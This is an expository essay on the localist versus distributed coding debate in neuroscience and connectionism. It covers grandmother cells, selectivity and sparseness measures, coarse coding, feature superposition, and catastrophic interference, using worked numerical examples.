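# Localist versus distributed coding: the debate in neuroscience and connectionism, and what it says about artificial neurons

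## What is the dispute, and what do its terms mean?

Localist and distributed coding are two accounts of how a network of neurons represents a thing such as a person, a word or a rule. Suppose you recognise your grandmother. On the localist account, your brain has neurons that fire for her and don't help represent anyone or anything else. On the distributed account, many neurons fire, each also helps represent other people and objects, and only the combination is specific to her. Neuroscientists have argued over this since the late 1960s, and psychologists who build network models joined in during the 1980s.

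A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, to other neurons, and physiologists usually summarize its activity as a firing rate in spikes per second. An artificial neural network consists of layers of elements, each holding a number that plays roughly the role of a firing rate. The word "unit" can refer to either a neuron or one of these elements. An activity pattern is the activity of every unit at one moment, such as (20, 0, 0, 40) for a network of four units.

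Nobody can write down that list for a whole brain. Physiologists have to rely on recordings, and for most of this history they recorded one neuron at a time. For *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque* (1972), Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender got usable results from 263 neurons in 17 monkeys, which were immobilised and under nitrous oxide. They pushed a fine metal electrode into the temporal lobe and studied only signals whose constant height and shape showed that they came from a single cell. A loudspeaker played the amplified spikes, so the experimenters could listen while they moved shapes across a screen in front of the monkey. Each such recording shows how one unit responds to many stimuli but almost nothing about what the rest of the brain is doing at the same moment, and much of the later confusion comes from this limitation.

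### From gnostic units to connectionism

Related ideas go back to at least 1890, when William James wrote of a "pontifical" cell to which consciousness is attached. Charles Sherrington in 1940 preferred "a million-fold democracy" of cells. According to *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002), the first detailed proposal came from the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski in 1967. Konorski started from the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel on the visual system, where cells at successive stages respond to more specific shapes and are less sensitive to exact position. He extrapolated that the top of the hierarchy should contain "gnostic" units for faces, hands, places and other things that people perceive, grouped into "gnostic fields". He also knew that damage to the inferior temporal cortex, on the underside of the temporal lobe, impairs visual discrimination in monkeys,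 and that some brain-damaged patients lose the ability to recognise faces. His theory accounted for both findings, because destroying a field would remove the ability to recognise things in its category.

The name "grandmother cell" came from a joke that Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In it, a neurosurgeon in the Urals finds some 18,000 neurons, rather than a single one, that respond only to a mother, "whether animate or stuffed, seen from before or behind". He removes all of them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy afterwards remembers the red dress that walked around the house, but not who wore it. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. The abstract of Gross's essay dates the story to 1967, but the novel appeared in 1969.

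Lettvin had not heard of Konorski, but Charles Gross, who was also at MIT then, knew of his work and thinks it probably primed his group for what they found. They first reported cells selective for hands in 1969, and their longer paper of 1972 describes how they came across one. After failing to drive a neuron with any light stimulus, they waved a hand in front of the screen and the neuron fired vigorously. They spent the next 12 hours testing paper cutouts, which they ranked by how strongly the cell responded. Similarity to the shadow of a monkey's hand, as judged by the experimenters, explained the ranking, and no simple physical dimension did. Fingers pointing up or sideways, as a monkey would see its own hand, had much more effect than fingers pointing down, which had little.

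Konorski took findings like these as confirmation, but they are somewhat weaker evidence than that. Gross and colleagues mention three units that preferred handlike shapes and at least three others that responded best to complex coloured pictures, such as photographs of faces or trees. They never worked out which feature of those pictures was crucial. And a cell for hands in general is not a cell for one particular hand, let alone one particular grandmother.

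The other founding text is Horace Barlow's 1972 paper "Single Units and Sensation: A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology?". Barlow, a British vision scientist, began with five "dogmas". The first, as listed in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, is that understanding nervous function requires looking at interactions between cells, rather than at anything larger or smaller. Another is that a perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each representing something about as complex as what a word represents. Barlow thought a percept has too many aspects for a single cell to represent, so he proposed a handful of "cardinal" cells per percept, using the name because cardinals rank below popes and are more numerous.

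In 1986, David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published the fully worked-out alternative in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes on networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the connections between them. This approach is called connectionism. The chapter on distributed representations, by Geoffrey Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, describes a concept as a pattern over many units, with each unit taking part in many concepts. Meanwhile, grandmother cells became a standard textbook topic, often as what Gross calls a "straw man".

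The dispute has returned because many units in large artificial networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated features of the input. Anyone trying to understand such a network one unit at a time needs to know whether single units represent anything.

### Four words for codes

A code is a rule that links things to activity patterns. In a localist code, each unit represents one thing from a stated set, such as letters or words, and helps represent nothing else in that set. In a distributed code, each thing is represented by a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

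"Dense" and "sparse" describe how many units are active at once. In a dense code, a large share of the units, around half, is active for any given stimulus, while in a sparse code only a few are. A distributed code can be dense or sparse. Rolls (2016), in *Cortical coding*, argues that the primate cortex uses a sparse distributed code, which would not be localist.

A localist code with one cell per thing is as sparse as a code can be, but a sparse code need not be localist. Codes therefore can't all be placed on a single line that runs from dense through sparse to localist. Explaining why requires distinguishing two quantities that the literature has often conflated.

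### Selectivity and sparseness

Selectivity measures how few of the possible stimuli one unit responds to, while sparseness measures how few of a population's units respond to one stimulus. Here are the firing rates, in spikes per second, of four invented units in response to five stimuli.

| | Grandmother | Neighbour | Dog | Teapot | Bicycle | *a* for the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
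| Unit B | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Unit C | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Unit D | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| *a* for the stimulus | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |

Selectivity runs along the rows and sparseness down the columns. If units were simply on or off, you could count: unit B responds to one stimulus in five, and the teapot activates one unit in four. Real firing rates are graded, so physiologists often use a measure that goes by the names of Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls. For a unit with rates $r_1, \dots, r_S$ to $S$ stimuli it is

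$$a = \frac{\left(\sum_{s} r_s / S\right)^2}{\sum_{s} r_s^2 / S},$$

the square of the mean rate divided by the mean of the squared rates. A unit that fires equally to everything gets 1. A unit that fires to exactly one stimulus gets $1/S$, and an on-off unit that fires to $k$ of them gets $k/S$, so the formula agrees with counting where counting works. For unit D the mean rate is 60/5 = 12, whose square is 144; the mean of the squares is (1600 + 400)/5 = 400; and 144/400 = 0.36. That is a bit below the 0.40 that counting would give, because D fires harder for one of its two stimuli. For sparseness you apply the same formula down a column. The grandmother column has mean 25 and mean square 700, which gives 625/700, or 0.89. Confusingly, a *low* value of *a* means high selectivity or high sparseness.

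The teapot activates only one of the four units, so its pattern is as sparse as four units allow, but that unit is A, which fires to everything. The grandmother's pattern is dense, even though three of the four units are quite selective for her. Extreme versions of the table give whole codes of each type. If B, C and D fall silent, every stimulus activates only A. This code is sparse but not selective, and it is useless because it can't distinguish the five stimuli. If instead all four units have B's profile, each is as selective as possible, but the grandmother activates all of them. This code is selective but not sparse, at least for the only stimulus it represents, and it is more or less what Lettvin's surgeon found.

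In the table as printed, 9 of the 20 entries are above zero, so the average unit responds to 45 per cent of the stimuli and the average stimulus activates 45 per cent of the units. These averages have to agree because they count the same entries. Selectivity and sparseness can differ for particular units and stimuli, or when somebody leaves the silent units out of one average.

Physiologists routinely leave out silent units, and the same stretch of cortex can look fairly distributed or very sparse depending on whether those units are counted. Rolls and Tovee (1995) measured neurons in the monkey temporal cortex with 68 stimuli, 23 of them faces. The average *a* per neuron was 0.65, against a minimum of 1/68, or about 0.015, for a neuron that fired to only one stimulus. After they subtracted each neuron's spontaneous firing, the average dropped to 0.33. Rolls adds that at least ten times as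 many neurons had not responded to any of the 68 stimuli. Counting silent units doesn't change the selectivity of the responding ones, but it lowers the population value. With ten silent units for each active one, a population value of 0.33 becomes 0.33/11, or 0.03.

The auditory cortex of awake rats has a milder version of the sparse but unselective code. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* reports that half the cells did not respond significantly to any of the simple sounds, and that responses in the rest were often brief and typically small. Only a small fraction of neurons fired vigorously to any given tone, even though frequency tuning was broad.

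In *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, Rolls and Treves (1990) clearly distinguished the two notions but treated them as equivalent, provided that the stimuli spread their activity evenly over the network. The rat data violate that condition. In *Characterizing the sparseness of neural codes*, Willmore and Tolhurst (2001) pointed out that people were using "sparse" in two ways. In the codes they tested, their measure of how peaked each unit's responses were did not correlate with population sparseness. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) found that earlier experimenters and modellers had implicitly treated the two as interchangeable.

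Rolls computes both and finds them close. In the monkey hippocampus, for instance, they are 0.34 per cell and 0.33 per stimulus over 64 locations in a room. He takes such agreement to imply that different neurons have more or less uncorrelated response profiles. This inference needs care, because the row and column averages in the invented table are also close, at 0.44 and 0.43, although B and C have identical profiles.

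Many papers now use the term "lifetime sparseness" for selectivity and reverse the scale, using $(1-a)/(1-1/n)$, where $n$ is the number of stimuli or units. Recent work on smell, *Target-dependent routing of sensory information in the olfactory system*, uses a scale of this type, on which values near 1 mean high selectivity. Unit D would score 0.80 on it. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* uses the term "a local code" for the top of the scale, where a single neuron is active for each stimulus. The teapot scores 1 by that standard, although no unit in the table stands for teapots.

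### What counts as a grandmother cell

The definitions of "grandmother cell" differ in ways that decide arguments. For Gross it is a neuron that responds only to "a single percept or even a single concept", and there may be many such neurons with the same response properties, so that losing one or two need not matter. Rolls equates grandmother-cell coding with a local representation, in which one neuron provides all the information that a given stimulus occurred, and he lists as a drawback that the loss of a single neuron may lose the representation. That objection works against his version and misses Gross's. (Gross's version has a cost of its own, namely that one ought to find duplicates. In the 1972 recordings few units matched, apart from clusters of two to five near each other, but 263 neurons is a tiny sample.)

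Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, quotes a third definition from the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, that a unit "codes for one familiar thing" and does not directly contribute to representing anything else. In a later blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers stresses the word "familiar". He writes that nobody ever proposed a cell for every face one might meet, so the shortage of neurons for all possible faces refutes a view that no one holds. He also allows the cell to respond more weakly to similar things, with identification happening once firing passes a threshold. Unit D fires to the neighbour, so Gross's wording rules it out, but under Bowers's definition it could well be a grandmother cell with a threshold somewhere between 20 and 40.

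Writers also disagree about whether a cell that responds to a category can be a grandmother cell. Roy counts cells for animals, cars or houses as grandmother cells because these are also complex concepts. Max, a commenter under Bowers's post, replies that a cell for a category, however narrow, is by definition not a grandmother cell. The hand cell therefore qualifies under Roy's definition but not under Max's. Rolls and Gross also read Barlow's 1972 paper differently. Rolls cites it for the speculation that one or a few grandmother cells represent an object, while Gross cites it as a criticism of grandmother cells.

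From here on, a grandmother cell is a neuron that stands for one familiar thing. The localist hypothesis is that brains use such cells, and it allows several redundant cells for the same thing. "Selectivity" refers to a unit and "sparseness" to a population. "Stands for" is a stronger claim than "responds to". Unit D responds to the neighbour, but whether it helps to represent her depends on whether the cells that receive its 20 spikes per second use them. A table of firing rates does not show this.

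## How does a distributed code work, and what does it gain?

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, grant that using one unit per thing is the most straightforward scheme and the easiest to understand. They argue for distributed codes mostly because a network that has them uses its units more efficiently. They propose such codes within a region of the brain. Mental images and sentence structures, for example, would still have separate modules, so evidence that the brain localises its functions doesn't count against their view.

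### Storing facts in shared weights

A unit in such a network multiplies the activity of each unit that feeds it by the strength, or weight, of the connection, then adds up the results. Learning changes the weights. Here is an invented network with four input units, each at +1 or −1, and one output unit that should give +1 for things that like onions and −1 for things that don't.

| | Input pattern | Output after a fact about chimpanzees | Output after a further fact about teapots |
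|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Gorilla | (1, 1, −1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Teapot | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | −1 |

All four weights start at zero. To store the fact that chimpanzees like onions, you add a quarter of the chimpanzee pattern to the weights, which gives (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25). The chimpanzee pattern now produces 1. The gorilla pattern produces 0.5 because it matches the chimpanzee pattern in three places out of four, even though you stored nothing about gorillas.

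Hinton and colleagues illustrate this automatic generalisation with an example: someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas like them too. In a localist network, learning the new fact changes the connections of the chimpanzee unit but not those of the gorilla unit, so the modeller has to add another process, usually the spread of activation from one concept's unit to the units for similar concepts. Hinton and colleagues admit that a localist network with spreading activation is hard to tell apart from a distributed one.

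We can now store the fact that teapots don't like onions by subtracting a quarter of the teapot pattern, which makes the weights (0, 0.5, −0.5, 0). The network reproduces both facts exactly, and no weight is reserved for either one. But storing the fact about teapots also changes the output for gorillas from 0.5 to 1, because the gorilla pattern happens to be closer to the opposite of the teapot pattern than to the teapot pattern itself.

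This is interference, and it comes from the same mechanism as the generalisation. You can prevent it by giving all things orthogonal patterns, meaning patterns whose products sum to zero, as the chimpanzee's and the teapot's do. You then lose the generalisation as well. (In bad cases new learning wipes out old learning, which modellers call catastrophic interference.)

The better remedy is to choose patterns with some structure. Suppose all apes share one part of their pattern and differ in the rest. The fact that chimpanzees like onions is then linked partly to the shared part and partly to the part specific to chimpanzees. If gibbons and orangutans turn out to dislike onions, the corrections cancel the link to the shared part, and liking onions stays linked only to the chimpanzee part. If the other apes like onions too, the link to the shared part gets stronger.

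A distributed network recalls memories by completing patterns. Given a partial description, such as an intelligent actor who is also a politician, the network starts from the units for those properties and settles into the stored pattern that fits best, even if part of the description is wrong. It can also settle into a plausible pattern that was never stored. Hinton and colleagues count this in favour of their theory, since human memory often reconstructs things this way.

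They also argue that a distributed network can acquire new concepts without new units, whereas a localist network needs a spare unit that already has suitable connections. In a network of a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that even one unit connects to all six units in a particular set is about one in a million. Relaying signals through intermediate units, as localists had proposed, ties up several units for each effective connection. A distributed network only needs slight changes to many existing weights to make a new pattern stable. They acknowledge that the hard part is choosing a pattern with the right similarities to the old ones.

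### Coarse coding

The chapter makes the surprising argument that broadly tuned units can represent a value more precisely than sharply tuned ones. Suppose 100 on-off units must represent the position of one dot in a square. A localist code could divide the square into 100 small tiles with one unit each, but this distinguishes only 10 positions along each side. Alternatively, 50 units could represent the horizontal position and 50 the vertical. This distinguishes 50 positions along each side, but it runs into the binding problem when there are two dots, because nothing indicates which horizontal value goes with which vertical one.

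Coarse coding instead gives each unit a large circular receptive field, the area in which a dot activates it, and lets the fields overlap. Scatter the centres of the fields at random, and give all of them radius $r$. Now move the dot along a straight line of length 1. The activity pattern changes every time the dot enters or leaves a field, so the number of changes measures how finely the code divides the line. The dot passes through every field whose centre lies within $r$ of the line. Those centres lie in a strip of length 1 and width $2r$, which contains about $2nr$ of the $n$ centres. Each field contributes one entry and one exit, so

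$$\text{number of changes} \approx 2 \times 2nr = 4nr.$$

For 100 units, that is 20 changes with radius 0.05 and 80 with radius 0.2. Each field covers an area of $\pi r^2$, so the average number of units active for one dot rises from about 0.8 to about 12.6. The figure of 20 makes the small fields look better than they are, because about 46 per cent of the square lies outside all of them and a dot there activates no units.

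In a space of $k$ dimensions the strip becomes a tube, whose cross-section grows as $r^{k-1}$, and accuracy is therefore proportional to

$$n\,r^{\,k-1}.$$

With one dimension, accuracy doesn't depend on the radius, so broad tuning gains nothing. Describing a short oriented edge in three-dimensional space takes six dimensions, and doubling the radius then multiplies the accuracy by 32. Hinton and colleagues suggest that large receptive fields in the visual cortex may serve to pinpoint an object's position, though people usually take them as a step towards ignoring it.

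The drawback is that coarse coding blurs items that are close together. If two dots fall in mostly the same fields, several other pairs of dots would produce about the same pattern. The paper's rule of thumb is that the diameter of the fields should be about equal to the spacing between things that are present at once. With a radius of 0.2, the dots should be about 0.4 apart, so the 80 changes are available only in a fairly empty scene. When so many things are present that localist units would be active half the time, coarse coding can only do worse than localist coding.

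Nearby positions also have similar patterns, so they tend to have similar effects on other units. Coarse coding is useful only where the right response to a position is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours. This is nearly always true of space at a fine enough scale, but not of words, since "cat" and "cot" look alike but have unrelated meanings.

### Arbitrary pairs, and what damage does

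Words are therefore a hard test, and Hinton and colleagues chose them for that reason. Between units for letters and units for features of meaning they place a layer of "word-set" units, each of which responds to a whole set of words, for instance all those that begin with the same two letters. An active word-set unit supports every feature of meaning that any of its words has. A feature turns on only if all the active word-set units support it. All the features of the right word pass this test. A wrong feature passes only if every active set happens to contain some other word with that feature. If a fraction $p$ of words has the feature, each set contains $w$ words and each word activates $u$ sets, the probability of this error is

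$$f = \left[1-(1-p)^{\,w-1}\right]^{u}.$$

With one word per set, the error $f$ is zero, as it should be for a localist layer. With $p = 0.01$, sets of 40 words and ten active sets per word, $f$ is about 0.000013, and the layer needs only a quarter as many units as there are words. Larger sets save more units but increase the error, which reaches about 10 per cent with 160 words per set.

They also trained a small network of this kind, with 30 letter units, 20 word-set units and 30 meaning units, on 20 three-letter words with randomly chosen meanings. It reached 99.9 per cent accuracy. With one word-set unit removed, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, spread over several words. Removing one unit from a localist layer with one unit per word would have eliminated one of the 20 words, giving an error rate of 5 per cent instead of 1.4. In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced exactly the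 meaning of another word. The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a patient with brain damage may read PEACH aloud as "apricot".

Random noise on the connections of the word-set units cut performance from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent. Retraining then restored performance much faster than the network had originally improved from that level. Words left out of the retraining also improved, although their meanings were unrelated to those of the retrained words. Every weight helped to store every word, so removing noise for some words removed it for others. A network with separate connections for each word would not behave like this, and the result is perhaps the chapter's clearest evidence of a distributed code. However, the simulation does not demonstrate any saving in units, because it used 20 word-set units for 20 words, as many as a localist layer would have needed.

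In some trained networks, though, the effect of damage depends on which unit is lost. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) trained a network with 16 intermediate units on a logic problem and removed those units one at a time. Removing units with more local roles caused more severe and specific deficits.

### What "distributed" means

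The examples so far use "distributed" for several different properties. The philosopher Tim van Gelder set out to separate them in 1991, in an analysis that LibreTexts summarises. A representation may be distributed merely because it is *extended*, which means that it uses many units for each thing, as Lettvin's 18,000 mother cells do. An extended code tolerates damage, but it could use a separate group of units for each thing, and then it wouldn't generalise at all. A representation may also be *coarse-coded*, which means that its units have broad, overlapping tuning.

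Van Gelder thought neither was enough and required that representations be *superposed*, meaning that the same resources represent several things. These resources can be units that take part in several patterns, or weights that store several associations, like the four weights in the onion network. The idea was already central to his doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989). Superposition comes in degrees, because two things may share only some units. Superposed storage also has limited capacity. A Hopfield network, which connects every unit to every other and settles into stored patterns, can hold fewer than about 0.2 patterns per unit.

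The definition also includes codes that few people would think of as distributed. LibreTexts objects that a classical semantic network, in which "robin" and "penguin" both link to "has wings", satisfies it. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, deal with such cases by specifying what a code is localist or distributed for. For example, one layer in McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 model of reading has a unit for each letter in each position, which makes it localist for letters but distributed for words.

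### Thorpe's four codes

The vision scientist Simon Thorpe gave the classic illustration in 1989. Four shapes in four colours make 16 objects, and Thorpe described four ways for on-off units to represent them, which seem to lie on a single scale from local to distributed. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of artificial networks, returned to these examples in *Distributed Representations* (2023), an informal note that borrows the 1986 chapter's title. He wanted to know how Thorpe's codes relate to feature superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions.

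The codes differ in what a downstream unit can read from them directly. The unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. The 16 objects can form 2¹⁶, or 65,536, different sets, and one might want the unit to fire for any of them.

| Thorpe's name | Units | What one unit responds to | Sets that one downstream unit can pick out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | one coloured shape | 65,536 |
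| Semi-local | 8 | one colour or one shape | 6,902 |
| Semi-distributed | fewer than 8 | several colours or several shapes | depends on the patterns |
| Highly distributed | 4 | half of the objects | 1,882 |

A downstream unit reading a local code can pick out any set of objects, because each object has its own weight. For example, it can fire for black circles and white triangles but not for white circles or black triangles. It cannot do this if it reads separate units for colours and shapes. The weights for black and circle would have to sum to more than the threshold, as would those for white and triangle, while the sums for black and triangle and for white and circle would have to stay at or below it. This is impossible because both pairs of sums add up to the same total. Hinton and colleagues had made the same point about dots. Their solution was to add units for some combinations. To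 accept "wig" and "leg" but not "weg" or "lig", a network needs units for the pairs "wi" and "le", which still takes fewer units than having one for every word.

The local code can also represent any collection of objects at once. In the semi-local code, however, a red circle with a blue square activates the same four units as a blue circle with a red square. This is the binding problem again, and it is related to what later authors call the superposition catastrophe. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes the equivalent in current artificial networks. If a network represents a scene by adding a "duck" pattern to a "capybara" pattern, the sum is the same whichever animal is sitting on the other. One solution is to transform each pattern according to its role before adding, as in $Ax + By$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two patterns and $A$ and $B$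 are fixed matrices. Hinton and colleagues proposed something similar in 1986, with patterns that stand for an identity in a role.

In the highly distributed code, the 16 objects use all 16 on-off patterns of four units. Olah notes that a downstream unit generally can't pick out most colours or shapes from this code, but that depends on how you assign the patterns. If you assign them at random, a given colour has about a 5 per cent chance (88 in 1,820) of being readable. If you reserve two units for colour and two for shape, each individual colour and shape is readable, though some pairs of colours are not. The semi-distributed code is based on this idea. For example, units A and B together mean green, and units D and E together mean square.

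### Composition against feature superposition

Olah concludes that Thorpe's codes don't lie on one scale. They differ in *composition*, the representation of an object through independent features that can combine, and in feature superposition. The semi-local code has composition without feature superposition. The highly distributed code, with patterns assigned arbitrarily, has the reverse. The local code has neither. (A code can also look distributed merely because its features don't line up with single units. If two features correspond to the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1), both units respond to both features, but a sum and a difference recover each one perfectly.)

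A distributed code can use its patterns to represent combinations of features (composition) or to represent more features than it has units (feature superposition), but doing more of one leaves fewer patterns for the other. Eight on-off units have 2⁸, or 256, patterns. If features can combine freely, $n$ of them make $2^n$ combinations, each of which needs its own pattern, so eight units can represent at most eight features. If only one thing is ever present at a time, the same eight units can represent 256 unrelated things.

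A code that represents objects by combining their features also lets learning generalise to objects that share those features. Suppose a downstream unit learns to respond to a red circle. In the semi-local code, the weights from "red" and "circle" both grow, so the unit also responds partly to red squares and blue circles, which is sensible. In a highly distributed code with arbitrary patterns, the response spreads to whichever objects happen to share active units with the red circle. In the local code, it doesn't spread to other objects.

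So the advantages claimed in 1986 come largely from different codes. In the ape example, generalisation comes from a shared part of the pattern, which is composition. The word-set layer saves units by superposing arbitrary pairs, where generalisation would only do harm. No example in the chapter has both advantages in full, and the counting argument implies that none could.

A partial version of both is possible if most combinations never occur. With colours and shapes on eight units, single objects use only 16 of the 256 patterns. The rest are unused because nothing is both red and green all over, which lets the semi-distributed code manage with fewer units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which Olah's note follows up, criticises neuroscientists for rarely treating the chance of features occurring together as central. An arm can reach for only one of several well-separated targets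 at a time, so a code for targets can be very compressed, but a code for the spatial frequencies in an image can't be, because white noise contains all of them at once.

Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering signals that are mostly zeros from few measurements, puts limits on the compromise. To recover $n$ features of which at most $k$ are active, the number of units must grow as $k \log(n/k)$. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of units if $k$ stays fixed, but only in proportion if a fixed share of all features is active. Recovery may also take more than a weighted sum of the units' activities. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives a proof that networks with fewer units than underlying variables are led to distributed codes that compressed sensing can decode.

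Tolerance of damage also trades off against capacity. Losing one unit from the four-unit code makes each of the 16 objects indistinguishable from one other, while losing one from the local code removes only a single object. The most distributed code in Thorpe's series is the most fragile because it has no spare patterns. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) reports the same trade-off for codes that store sequences. Codes built to use the full capacity of one bit per unit lost that capacity quickly as noise rose slightly, while codes made by adding random patterns were robust to it.

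"Capacity" can also mean the number of patterns that a network's weights can store, rather than the number its units can display. A network can display the most patterns when around half its units are active. But Rolls and Treves found that some associative memories can store more patterns when the patterns are sparse, because sparse patterns overlap less. Plaut and McClelland expect the best density to depend on the task. Networks learn denser patterns when similar inputs need similar outputs, which helps them generalise. Sparser patterns reduce interference in tasks such as recognising words and faces, where similar inputs don't need similar outputs.

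## Why did some modellers keep one unit per concept?

McClelland and Rumelhart, who later championed distributed codes, built the best-known localist model. In *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception* (1981), they set out to explain why people see letters better when the letters belong to a word. In a 1969 experiment, Reicher briefly showed people a word, an unpronounceable string or a single letter, then a patterned mask, and asked which of two letters had appeared in a given position. When he showed a word, both options made a word. After WORD, the choice might be between D and K, so knowing English didn't help people guess. They still did better with words than with strings or even single letters.

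### A unit for every word

The model has three layers. Units in the bottom layer detect strokes, such as the diagonal at the lower right of an R. The middle layer has a unit for each letter in each of four positions, and the top layer has one unit for each four-letter word. The unit for "time" and the unit for T in first position excite each other. Letter units inhibit the units for words they don't fit, and word units inhibit each other because a string can be only one word.

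At each time step, a unit adds up the weighted activity of its active neighbours, counting inhibition as negative. If the total $n$ is positive, its activity $a$ changes to

$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \theta\,(a - r) + n\,(1 - a).$$

The middle term pulls the unit back towards its resting level $r$, which is higher for common words, and $\theta$ sets how fast. The factor $(1-a)$ keeps the activity from going above 1. (A similar factor sets a minimum when $n$ is negative.)

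Suppose each matching letter adds 0.1 and each mismatching letter subtracts 0.1. BLUR then gives the unit for "blur" an input of 0.4 and the unit for "blue" an input of 0.2, so both become active, and then "blur" suppresses "blue". The word units also send activity back to their letters. This feedback is the model's explanation of Reicher's result, since a letter shown on its own receives much less of it.

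People also see letters better in pronounceable non-words such as MAVE, for which the model has no unit. MAVE partly activates the units for words like "have", "gave" and "make", which together strengthen the activation of its letters. The word layer is therefore localist for the words in its vocabulary, but it responds to MAVE with a pattern of activity over several words' units.

Mike Page, a psychologist at the University of Hertfordshire, built a general defence on models of this type. *Connectionist modelling in psychology* (Page, 2000) defines localist models by the presence of localist units, and allows them to have distributed layers too. His restatement, *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems* (Page, 2017), requires each familiar thing of the relevant type to have at least one unit that responds maximally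 to it. That unit may also respond to other things, as the "blue" unit does, so the requirement is weaker than demanding that a unit contribute to nothing else.

Part of the appeal is that a modeller can see what such a network is doing. The connections of the "time" unit contain the model's knowledge that TIME is a word, and you can change them without affecting any other word. Plaut and McClelland, in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, their reply to Page's manifesto, think this gives the modeller too much freedom. For example, Page could explain the effect of the age at which people learned a word by adding three assumptions, but he could have explained the absence of the effect just as well by leaving them out. They would rather let a network learn its own representations and see whether the effect appears. That is a fair complaint about models wired by hand, but it doesn't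 show that a network left to learn would avoid localist units.

### Learning without overwriting

Page's other main argument is about memory. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a distributed network on 17 addition facts involving the number 1, such as 4 + 1, until it had learned them. They then trained it on 17 facts involving the number 2. Within five learning trials, its score on the first set fell from 100 to 20 per cent. After five more it was 1 per cent, and by the fifteenth trial the network got nothing right. People forget more gradually. In an experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, "dax" with "regal" for example, and then gradually forgot these pairs as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables.

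The invented network that learned who likes onions can show how catastrophic interference happens. It has stored that chimpanzees like onions (+1) and teapots don't (−1), with weights of (0, 0.5, −0.5, 0), and its guess for gorillas is +1. Now suppose gorillas turn out to dislike onions:

1. The gorilla pattern (1, 1, −1, 1) produces +1 where the target is −1, so the error is −2.
2. The learning rule adds a quarter of the error times the pattern, which changes the weights to (−0.5, 0, 0, −0.5).
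3. The output for gorillas is now −1, as it should be. But the outputs for chimpanzees and teapots, which use the same weights, have both gone to 0.

The rule used only the error on the gorilla fact, and nothing in it protected the other two. Yet the network can reproduce all three facts exactly with the weights (−1, 0.5, −0.5, −1). It can find these weights if you interleave the facts, applying the same rule to chimpanzee, teapot and gorilla in turn.

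| | Target | Before the gorilla fact | After it | After one interleaved round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Teapot | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| Gorilla | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each round halves the remaining error. A localist network doesn't need the rounds, because the gorilla fact changes only the gorilla unit's connections.

The loss can also be less complete than it looks. Later researchers found that networks that had apparently forgotten everything could often, though not always, relearn it very quickly.

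*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) argued that the brain solves the problem by interleaving new memories with old ones. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, then reinstates it repeatedly in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Each repetition changes the connections there slightly, so the neocortex can gradually learn what the new and old memories have in common.

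The theory was meant to explain a strange pattern of amnesia. Surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampal system from both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM. He then had a profound deficit in forming new memories and had lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but his more remote memories seemed to be spared. In some severe cases of such amnesia, the loss reaches back 15 years or more. After the damage, recent memories can even be worse than older ones. In two experiments, rats that lost the hippocampus within 24 hours of an experience performed at chance, while rats that lost it later did much better. Two stores, one of which simply fades faster, could explain why old memories survive but not why recent ones are worse, so the memory must have changed in the time before the later surgery.

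Page accepts that the hippocampus learns fast, but objects to the inference that the cortex must therefore use distributed codes. Slow learning is useful even without distributed codes, for instance to average over many happy faces and find what they share. He also points to a gap in the mechanism, writing that "cortex cannot mark its own homework." To restore the chimpanzee fact in the table, something has to supply its target of 1, but by then the network's own answer is 0.

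One proposed solution is to feed the old network random inputs before the new learning begins, record its answers, and train it on those along with the new facts. Page doubts that this can work for arbitrary pairings such as faces and names, because a few random samples reveal little about the rest. People also keep meeting most of the things they know about, so experience also supplies correct answers to train on. Page's objection seems weak for those things, but much stronger for the name of somebody you last saw ten years ago.

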